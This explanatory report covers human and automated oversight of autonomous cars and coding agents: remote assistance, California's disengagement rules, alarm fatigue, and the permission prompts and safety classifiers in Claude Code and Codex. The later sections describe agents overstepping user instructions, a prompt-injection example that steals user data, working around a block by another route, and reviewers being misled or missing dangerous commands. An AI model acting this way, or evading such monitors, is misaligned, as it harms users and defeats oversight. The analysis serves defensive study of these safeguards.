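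Waymo's published figures leave a very wide range for how often its cars send questions to remote agents. If 70 agents answered two questions a minute without a break, they could handle 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, so that would be about one question every three miles. If the agents spent only 1 percent of their time on questions, it would be about one every 280 miles. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation or to say when it would have enough capacity for faster responses.

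To judge whether a company is ready for a blackout, regulators would need to know how many requests its agents can handle at once and how long cars wait when more arrive. An average wouldn't show this, because Waymo's agents could have a quiet year and still fall behind in one evening.

Markey's staff also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. Half of its agents worked there, and they needed a local driving licence but not a US one. Waymo says that all its agents hold a licence and that it reviews their driving history. The senator's concern is reasonable because local traffic rules differ, but the one wrong answer that federal investigators have described came from an agent in Michigan.

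The transmission delays in the report also varied between companies. May Mobility gave a typical delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500, while Motional's messages took 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 from agent to car. No federal standard sets an acceptable delay for remote assistance.

Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on a bill to regulate remote assistance agents' locations and qualifications, transmission delays and companies' reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A limit on transmission delay would matter most for remote driving and would have done little for the cars in San Francisco, which had to wait for an agent to become free.

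## California's disengagement records and why the state dropped them

Companies don't publish how often their driverless cars ask remote agents for help, but from 2014 California made them report how often their test cars disengaged. The California DMV ended these reports on 28 April 2026 because it concluded they offered no meaningful safety insights.

### What companies reported

California required each company with a permit to test automated cars on public roads to report once a year how many miles its cars had driven themselves, and when and why the technology had disengaged. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a reportable disengagement as one in which the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies therefore had to report both takeovers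 that followed a request and takeovers that the driver began unprompted.

In the last cycle, from December 2024 to November 2025, test cars drove more than 9 million miles, nearly half of them driverless, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, calculated the average miles driven per disengagement for three companies.

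| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's figure is rough because it depends on only 20 events. With the same cars and roads, chance could easily have produced 12 or 30, which would put the figure between about 40,000 and 100,000 miles per event. The gaps between the three companies are too large for chance to explain, but they don't show whose cars were safer.

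### How the press and companies used the ratio

Consumer Watchdog wrote that the data was not "a vote of confidence" for a robotaxi service that Nuro was preparing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Apple's miles per disengagement rose from one to 118 in a year, while the company drove far fewer test miles. Better software could explain the rise, but so could easier routes or a change in what Apple counted as a disengagement.

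Companies cited the ratio when it improved but also criticised it. In 2019, Waymo's blog reported a rise from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, as Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) noted. The next year, Waymo wrote that the ratio gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, advertised one "reportable disengagement" per 28,520 miles in 2020. The Robot Report listed both companies among those that considered the reports misleading, but called the reports the best information available.

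The California DMV itself said that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

### How the safer fleet can have the worse ratio

Each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report. Cruise referred to "reportable" disengagements, which implies that it had others it did not report. The DMV later described the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine one, but the figures don't fit that description. Waymo reported 174 disengagements. If its test drives had averaged 200 miles and each had ended with someone switching the automation off, it would have had almost 17,000. Companies evidently left out routine deactivations, and nobody outside could check what each company counted.

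The ratio also depends on the test drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) separates passive disengagements, which the car starts after detecting a problem, from active ones, which the driver starts when the car has detected nothing. The count is too high when a nervous driver takes over needlessly and too low when an inattentive one misses a failure.

Suppose two fleets each drive 100,000 miles. Fleet A's software fails dangerously once every 4,000 miles in the city and once every 20,000 miles on freeways, and the fleet drives mostly in the city. Fleet B's software fails twice as often on both kinds of road, but the fleet drives mostly on freeways.

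| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Freeway miles | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Dangerous failures in the city | 20 | 10 |
| Dangerous failures on freeways | 1 | 8 |
| Failures that the drivers catch | 21 | 15 |
| Needless takeovers | 29 | 0 |
| Reported disengagements | 50 | 15 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 6,667 |

Fleet B's ratio is more than three times as good, although its software is worse everywhere and its drivers missed three dangerous failures. Even if every driver had caught every failure and never taken over needlessly, the choice of roads would have put fleet B ahead, with 5,556 miles per disengagement to fleet A's 4,762.

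The reports also left out most of the driving by the largest company. Companies did not have to report disengagements in simulation, on private roads, in other states or on trips under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. That is about 22 million miles a year, but its last disengagement report covered 3.3 million. A company usually tests new software and unfamiliar areas before it offers rides, so the reports may have covered mainly the driving in which it had the least confidence.

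### Causes, and who began the disengagement

The reports also gave a cause for each disengagement, which can be more informative than the count. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) used language-processing software to extract causes from the companies' descriptions. It sorted them into human, system and environmental factors, and distinguished failures of perception, planning and control. It also tested whether the causes differed depending on whether the car or the driver began the disengagement.

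Starting with the 2020 data, the DMV published whether the car or the driver had initiated each disengagement. If the car initiated it, its self-diagnosis had signaled a problem. If the driver did, either the car had missed a problem or the driver was being cautious. The share initiated by drivers therefore doesn't measure how often cars missed problems, and a company could lower it by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

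A car can disengage its automated driving by mistake. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a street sign within 2.5 seconds after its automated driving shut down. According to the federal investigation cited by the California State Assembly, a diagnostic function may have misread a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location. If so, the shutdown put the car in more danger than the supposed fault had. In a tally of disengagements, this event would count the same as an orderly handover.

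### Predicting a disengagement seven seconds ahead

Recorded disengagements can also be used to train a model to predict new ones, as Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues did in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020). No public data was suitable. California's records described each disengagement in words, but the model needed measurements from the seconds before it. BMW supplied three months of data from its research cars.

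The model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes measurements in order. Its input was data on the car's motion and the number of objects the car had detected, taken from up to ten seconds before each disengagement. The model needed no access to the driving software, so in principle it could work with any automated car. It predicted failures up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80 percent accuracy.

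Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis, compared this input with two others and then combined all three.

| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering and acceleration | 78.8% |
| The path the car planned to take | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

The combined version still predicted over 86 percent of failures seven seconds ahead, and it raised false alarms in less than 15 percent of the uneventful sequences. Most alert drivers could take the wheel within seven seconds, though many would not yet have checked their mirrors.

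The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem than it looks. Mfgrobots describes the data for an earlier combined version as 14 hours of driving with about 2,500 interventions. That would be one every 20 seconds, so the 14 hours probably consisted of ten-second clips, about half of which led up to an intervention. An hour of ordinary driving contains 360 such clips, nearly all uneventful, so a false-alarm rate of 15 percent would produce about 54 false alarms, or almost one a minute. Drivers would soon ignore them. A car could still use such a signal to slow down slightly or increase its following distance, because doing so needlessly would do little harm.

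The method is only partly an external check. It ignores the driving software's confidence, but it uses the same cameras, and the 2020 version relied on the car's own count of objects. It also learns from past problems, so it can predict only situations similar to those in its training data, as TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* acknowledges.

Kuhn's thesis describes a more independent approach by Fridman and colleagues, who ran a second steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot. Their system predicted a disengagement when the two disagreed enough, and it was 90 percent accurate five seconds ahead. The accuracies are hard to compare because the cars, the drivers and the mix of eventful and uneventful driving all differed.

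All these models learn to predict when people or cars disengage, not when the car is about to do something dangerous. If test drivers often take over out of caution, a model trained on their takeovers learns that caution too. *DRARL* (2025) tries to separate disengagements that reflect a failure of the driving software from casual ones, which don't. It generates 1,000 possible next positions for each nearby road user and checks whether the actual movement was extremely unlikely, as when a pedestrian who seemed about to yield speeds up. In one test it correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 frames (92.5 percent) as casual disengagements. When the reasons for disengagements were used in training, the collision rates in two test scenarios were 0 and 6 percent, compared with 45 and 42 percent under a standard training method.

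False alarms remain a problem in newer work. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) looked at simulated drives that had ended safely and predicted which encounters with other vehicles would lead to a failure if conditions changed slightly. Its classifiers used only distance, relative speed and time to collision. In all but one scenario, they found 64 to 86 percent of the failure-prone encounters, but only 12 to 41 percent of the encounters they flagged were failure-prone. That may be good enough for choosing what to test next, where a false alarm wastes only computing time.

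### The four reports that replaced disengagements

The DMV's first draft, from August 2024, would have expanded reporting by making disengagement reports monthly and adding reporting duties for commercial services. San Francisco's transport agency welcomed both changes (SFMTA (2024)), but the industry opposed any expansion. In December 2025 the DMV sided with the companies and removed the disengagement reports altogether.

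The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the new rules, and the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains which permits they apply to. Monthly reports on test cars began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports on commercial cars were due by 30 September.

| Report | What a company must report | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Test cars with a driver, and commercial Level 3 cars |
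| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active lane and can't continue until someone retrieves or drives it | Test and commercial cars |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Test cars only |
| Miles travelled | The total distance driven | Test and commercial cars |

For each system failure during testing, the company must give the time, the place and a cause in plain language. It must report the failure even if a simulation suggests nothing bad would have happened. The DMV can request technical information from up to 30 seconds before the event, the kind of data Kuhn and colleagues needed. Companies must also submit crash reports in the federal format, whichever permit they hold.

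The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that the old reports mixed real failures with precautionary and routine takeovers, and that the new ones should reflect how the system performs instead of how cautious a company is. The change removes one of the distortions in the example, because fleet A's 29 needless takeovers would no longer count.

The companies' arguments were less convincing. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says they preferred more direct measures of safety, such as crash rates compared with human drivers. That makes sense for a fleet that drives tens of millions of miles a year, but a company with 157,561 test miles may have too few crashes to compare. Many companies also argued that disengagements, system failures and immobilisations all describe a car reaching a minimal risk condition. But when a test driver takes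 over, the car usually keeps driving, so it hasn't reached one.

### Objections and remaining gaps

SFMTA (2025) called the new category of system failure "entirely subjective", though it did not necessarily oppose dropping disengagement reports. The definition covers malfunctions that keep the system from driving reliably, including degraded performance. Suppose a car fails to predict that a pedestrian will cross, and the test driver brakes, though the sensors and computers are working and the software is running as written. One company might report a failure of perception and another a precaution by the driver. The DMV expected its reporting templates to standardise the data, but SFMTA objected that the public could not see them.

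Companies also have a reason to interpret the term narrowly. Under the December 2025 text, a company has to report its system failures from the previous year when applying to expand its driverless testing.

The braking report is more objective, since a computer can apply the thresholds. The company must also state what the car braked for, and one of the options is "no recognized object", which could reveal false alarms. The DMV limited the report to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there, and because companies had warned that they would have to submit too much unimportant data. SFMTA replied that San Francisco has almost no roads with a limit of 35 mph or more apart from freeways. Sudden braking for pedestrians on its streets would therefore go unreported, although a car can kill a pedestrian at lower speeds. SFMTA proposed including any braking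 that involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist, which would have captured much of the missing data without requiring companies to report every hard stop in traffic.

A high count of hard braking is also ambiguous, because a car may brake hard either when it responds well to a sudden hazard or when it notices one late. If regulators or newspapers treat a low count as good, companies will have some reason to make their cars brake less hard, and Uber's suppression of emergency braking in Tempe shows how dangerous that can be.

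Immobilisation reports are the clearest improvement, because they cover commercial driverless cars, which the old reports left out. But as SFMTA pointed out, a car waiting for remote advice may not count as immobilised, even if it waits for half an hour. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars drove on by themselves after nearly all their long stops, so only the few dozen cars that workers had to retrieve would clearly have met the new definition. The rules also don't require companies to report how often their cars request remote assistance.

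SFMTA had asked for miles by county and large city, but the DMV requires only totals. A company can still improve its miles per system failure or immobilisation by driving on easier roads, as it could with miles per disengagement.

The reports are weakest when a commercial driverless car makes a mistake without detecting it. If a Waymo car drives into a closed freeway lane but does not crash or become immobilised, the company would report only the miles, because commercial cars are exempt from the braking report. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees such a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no specified penalty.

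## Permission prompts in coding agents and alarm fatigue

Drivers would soon ignore a warning that sounded needlessly every minute, and industrial plant operators have had to deal with far more frequent alarms. On Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A control valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel that could then empty only through the pipes to the flare, which burns off excess gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and the fires burned until Tuesday evening.

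*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), attributes the explosion to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems. One of these was an excessive number of alarms, which made the operators' response less effective. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to HSE's full report of 1997.

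### Limits on alarm rates

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. It recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The later international standard IEC 62682 has almost the same limits, according to *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by the engineering company ABB.

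IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage effectively, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The rate at Milford Haven was 25 times that. A flood can also last much longer. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes a count of 8,500 alarms during one 12-hour shift at an Esso plant, about half the Milford Haven rate.

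HSE also says every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a defined response, with enough time to carry it out. ABB adds that normal events such as "pump stopped" should not raise alarms. Until the 1970s, each alarm took up space on a control panel and engineers had to justify it, but software made extra alarms easy to add. ABB reports that a redesign at an Egyptian gas plant cut alarms from 400 to 8 per ten minutes.

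In an alarm flood, operators don't have time to deal with each alarm. Alarm fatigue, in which people pay less attention to signals when most of them need no action, can occur even when people have plenty of time.

### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Users of coding agents have time to respond, because the agent waits for their answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's language-model programming agent, originally showed a permission prompt before every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The software around the model produces these prompts, unlike pauses that the agent itself starts.

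Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent by August and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users review actions carelessly. Suppose five of every 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous. A reviewer who rejected only those five would approve 99.5 percent, more than real users do. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

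The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any Python or JavaScript program run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), however, cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have shifted their attention from single prompts to the work as a whole.

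Some prompts are also impossible to review properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run setup.py permits whatever code the file contains, and even an attentive user can't tell from the command alone what that code will do.

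### The test with 1,053 dangerous commands

In August, Anthropic published a more direct test of whether people read the prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the command. Each of the 1,053 testers saw one such prompt, and 13.6 percent rejected it. Anthropic's automated classifier, a separate model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

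Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two reviewers caught. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943 of them, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers rejected 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but just 5 percent of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. People might do better if the classifier handled the routine requests and they saw only a few prompts a day, but the study did not test that.

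Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The limit in EEMUA 191 works out to about 48 alarms per eight-hour shift for a plant operator, so testers who had answered 50 prompts had already exceeded it.

The fall is consistent with alarm fatigue, but differences between testers could also explain it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late figures may include more people who were careless from the start.

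Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood the commands. They also had little to lose, since they were paid testers working in a temporary environment. A developer working on a company's customer database would probably read more carefully, though how much more is hard to say.

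### Why users reject plans more often

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts work. Users rejected 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan describes the intended work in ordinary language, and users see it while they are still thinking about what they want. Rejecting a poor plan can prevent a lot of wasted work.

This shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes. But they can reject a safe plan for taking the wrong approach, so this isn't evidence that they would notice a dangerous one, and the 39 percent isn't comparable with the 13.6 percent from the test.

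Other systems rely on plans too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ACE, a design that replaces step-by-step prompts with a single decision about an abstract plan. Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan and, later, the finished code changes. The user then makes fewer decisions and has more information for each.

The weakness is that a plan leaves out details, and one of them may be dangerous. "Remove unused data" is a reasonable step, but the command that carries it out might delete the wrong table.

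### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, the classifier takes over most of the reviewing from the user. The agent can read and search files without the classifier's approval because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, since the user can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

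The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. The agent therefore can't persuade it that a deletion is safe, and hostile text on a web page the agent has read doesn't reach it. This gives the classifier some independence from the agent, although both are Claude models and may share some weaknesses.

The classifier checks each action against more than twenty blocking rules, then a list of exceptions, then what the user has authorised. Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete them from a shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

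The system that screens the agent's actions works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to block each action and errs towards blocking. The second examines only the flagged actions and reasons through each one. In March, Anthropic reported how often each version blocked harmless actions, based on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. It also reported how often each version missed dangerous actions, based on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped the user's instructions.

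| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

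When an action is blocked, the refusal and the reason for it normally go to the agent rather than the user. The agent then usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. If the agent is running in a mode where it can't ask anyone, the process ends instead.

This makes false alarms less disruptive, since most only require another attempt. It also creates a risk that the agent achieves the blocked result by other means. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, and the limits of three and 20 stop an agent that keeps trying actions the classifier blocks. The limits don't help if the second method looks harmless to the classifier.

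### A thousand actions with five dangerous ones

The table applies the published rates to 1,000 actions, again assuming that five of them are dangerous.

| | Users answering prompts | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 29 | 4 |
| Share of rejections that are dangerous actions | 2% | 53% |

If five of 1,000 actions are harmful, users reject about 0.7 of them (13.6 percent). They reject 30 actions in total (3 percent), so about 29 of the rejected actions are harmless. The classifier flags about 4.5 of the five harmful actions (89 percent) and about 4 of the 995 harmless ones (0.4 percent).

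These rates come from different tests, so the table is only a rough guide. The catch rates are from the August study, which used clearly dangerous commands. The classifier's false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic employees in March, while the users' rejection rate covers Claude Code more widely. At the 17 percent miss rate from March, the classifier would catch 4.2 of the five.

Many of the users' 29 rejections are probably not false alarms in the usual sense. A user may reject a safe command because it is slow or solves the wrong problem. The classifier doesn't check the quality of the agent's work, so users who stop reading prompts lose a chance to correct the agent early.

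As with the robots' failure detectors, a larger share of alarms are false when real problems are rarer. If one action in 2,000 were dangerous, the classifier would still block about four harmless actions per 1,000 but would catch a dangerous one only about once every 2,200 actions, so roughly nine in ten blocks would be false alarms. If every block went to the user, fatigue could set in again, although at four interruptions per 1,000 actions it would take much longer.

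### Objections to the test

Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if people leave its agents running longer. The outside vendor and the published counts make the result more credible, but they don't show how well the test represents ordinary work. The test commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to recognise than the real cases from March.

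*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed far more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but points out that even in Anthropic's own study, the classifier missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. For example, instructions in a software package could direct the agent to download files with a helper program before running the package's tests, and the helper could steal the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this and wants more independent evidence. Willison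 instead favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This supports the August test with evidence from real work, but users chose their own mode. If they chose manual approval for riskier work, that could explain some of the gap. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

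Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is sensible if the reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. It has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can still choose a manual mode, which asks before most edits, shell commands and network connections (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*).

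### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reduces permission prompts mainly by running in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It can work within these limits without asking, and it requests approval when an action would exceed them.

OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff as Anthropic found among its users. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python". Their system, Auto-review, sends requests at the sandbox boundary to a separate agent instead of the user. They call this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox itself does not change.

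Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Crossed the boundary with Auto-review's approval | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Users answered three prompts instead of the 720 they would have had to answer in manual mode. The sandbox accounts for most of the actions that need no review, and it doesn't have to judge whether an action is dangerous. Plant engineers are similarly advised to remove alarms that need no response. The sandbox takes some effort to set up, because many ordinary tasks need the network or files outside the project.

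Auto-review approved 99 percent of requests, an even higher rate than Claude Code's users. As with the users, the approval rate alone doesn't show how good the reviewing is. In a separate test, auto-review denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far. That is close to the 89 percent in Anthropic's study, but the two tests used different cases, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

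Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against both products. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off, so nearly all of the difference seems to come from the models that do the work, not the reviewers. Auto-review did help GPT-5.6 Sol, since 19.03 percent of the attacks succeeded when the model had full access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the figures may be out of date.

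Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. In their tests, attackers sometimes misled it into approving commands. A model that hides its intentions could also write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

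## Agents' own pauses and confidence compared with tests of their work

A coding agent can also stop on its own, without a permission prompt, to ask the user a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared such pauses with users' interruptions in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

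### Why Claude Code pauses and why users interrupt it

| Why the agent paused | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
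| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A Claude model sorted the pauses and interruptions into these groups, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

As users gained experience, the share of turns they interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 percent, and the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20 to over 40 percent. Anthropic broke down the agent's pauses by task complexity rather than user experience, so its figures don't show whether the agent also asks experienced users more often.

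The study counts pauses but does not show that they came at the right moments. Anthropic itself warns that the agent may stop at the wrong time or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks have more steps, so even an agent that paused at random would pause more often on them. Users' interruptions are more informative. The most common reason, in about a third of them, was to supply context or a correction that the agent had not asked for. In some of these cases the agent probably failed to ask when it should have, although it might have asked a minute later.

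To judge the timing of an agent's pauses, researchers need to know which tasks the agent would have failed. They can find out by asking it to estimate its chance of success and then testing the finished work.

### Calibration and discrimination in ten tasks

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. A calibrated agent would complete about eight of every ten tasks that it rates at 80 percent. An agent that completes only three of ten such tasks is overconfident by 50 percentage points.

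The agent also gives the three successes and the seven failures the same score, so its confidence has no discrimination, which is how well scores separate successes from failures. Researchers usually measure discrimination as they do for robots' failure detectors, by how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts a tie as half. All 21 pairings of a success with a failure are ties here, so the result is 50 percent, the same as guessing.

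| Agent | Confidence in the three successes | Confidence in the seven failures | Average confidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 70% | 76% | 100% |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help decide which tasks to hand back. Agent C is badly overconfident, yet requiring it to ask whenever its confidence is below 80 percent would catch all seven failures and no successes. Developers can correct overconfidence afterwards by moving the threshold, as conformal prediction does for robots, but this can't fix scores that don't distinguish failures from successes.

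### Confidence before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real software projects. One agent did each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agents could read the files but not run the tests. In one condition, they had to look for bugs in the finished work before giving an estimate.

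| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Confidence before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Confidence after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Confidence after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination before the task | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Discrimination after the task | 58% | 51% | 55% |

Seeing the finished work did not improve the agents' ability to tell successes from failures and may have reduced it, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the estimated chance of success before the task was 45 percent because the right name for a browser setting was hard to determine. The estimate rose to 82 percent after the agent had written some tidy code, but the code failed.

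During the work, Claude's average confidence fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters. It fell slightly more on the tasks that Claude went on to complete than on those it failed, so a rule that returned the task to the user when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failed ones.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 programming tasks. All ten were overconfident. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete but also rose slowly on those they would fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail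 at the end than after the first step.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models would decline work they were likely to fail. Each model was offered a series of nine contracts for small programming tasks, half of which it could do, and gained a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half and made money. It had not become better at telling which tasks it could do, so it seems to have had some useful information from the start but used it only after failures made it more cautious. The models' decisions mostly fitted their own estimates of their chances of success, which were too high.

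These models are old by late 2026. On Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, the best models complete about 99 percent of tasks in a later version of SWE-bench Pro, so an agent using one of them isn't overconfident if it states 95 percent confidence in its success. But it could state 99 percent for every task and be perfectly calibrated without identifying any of its failures.

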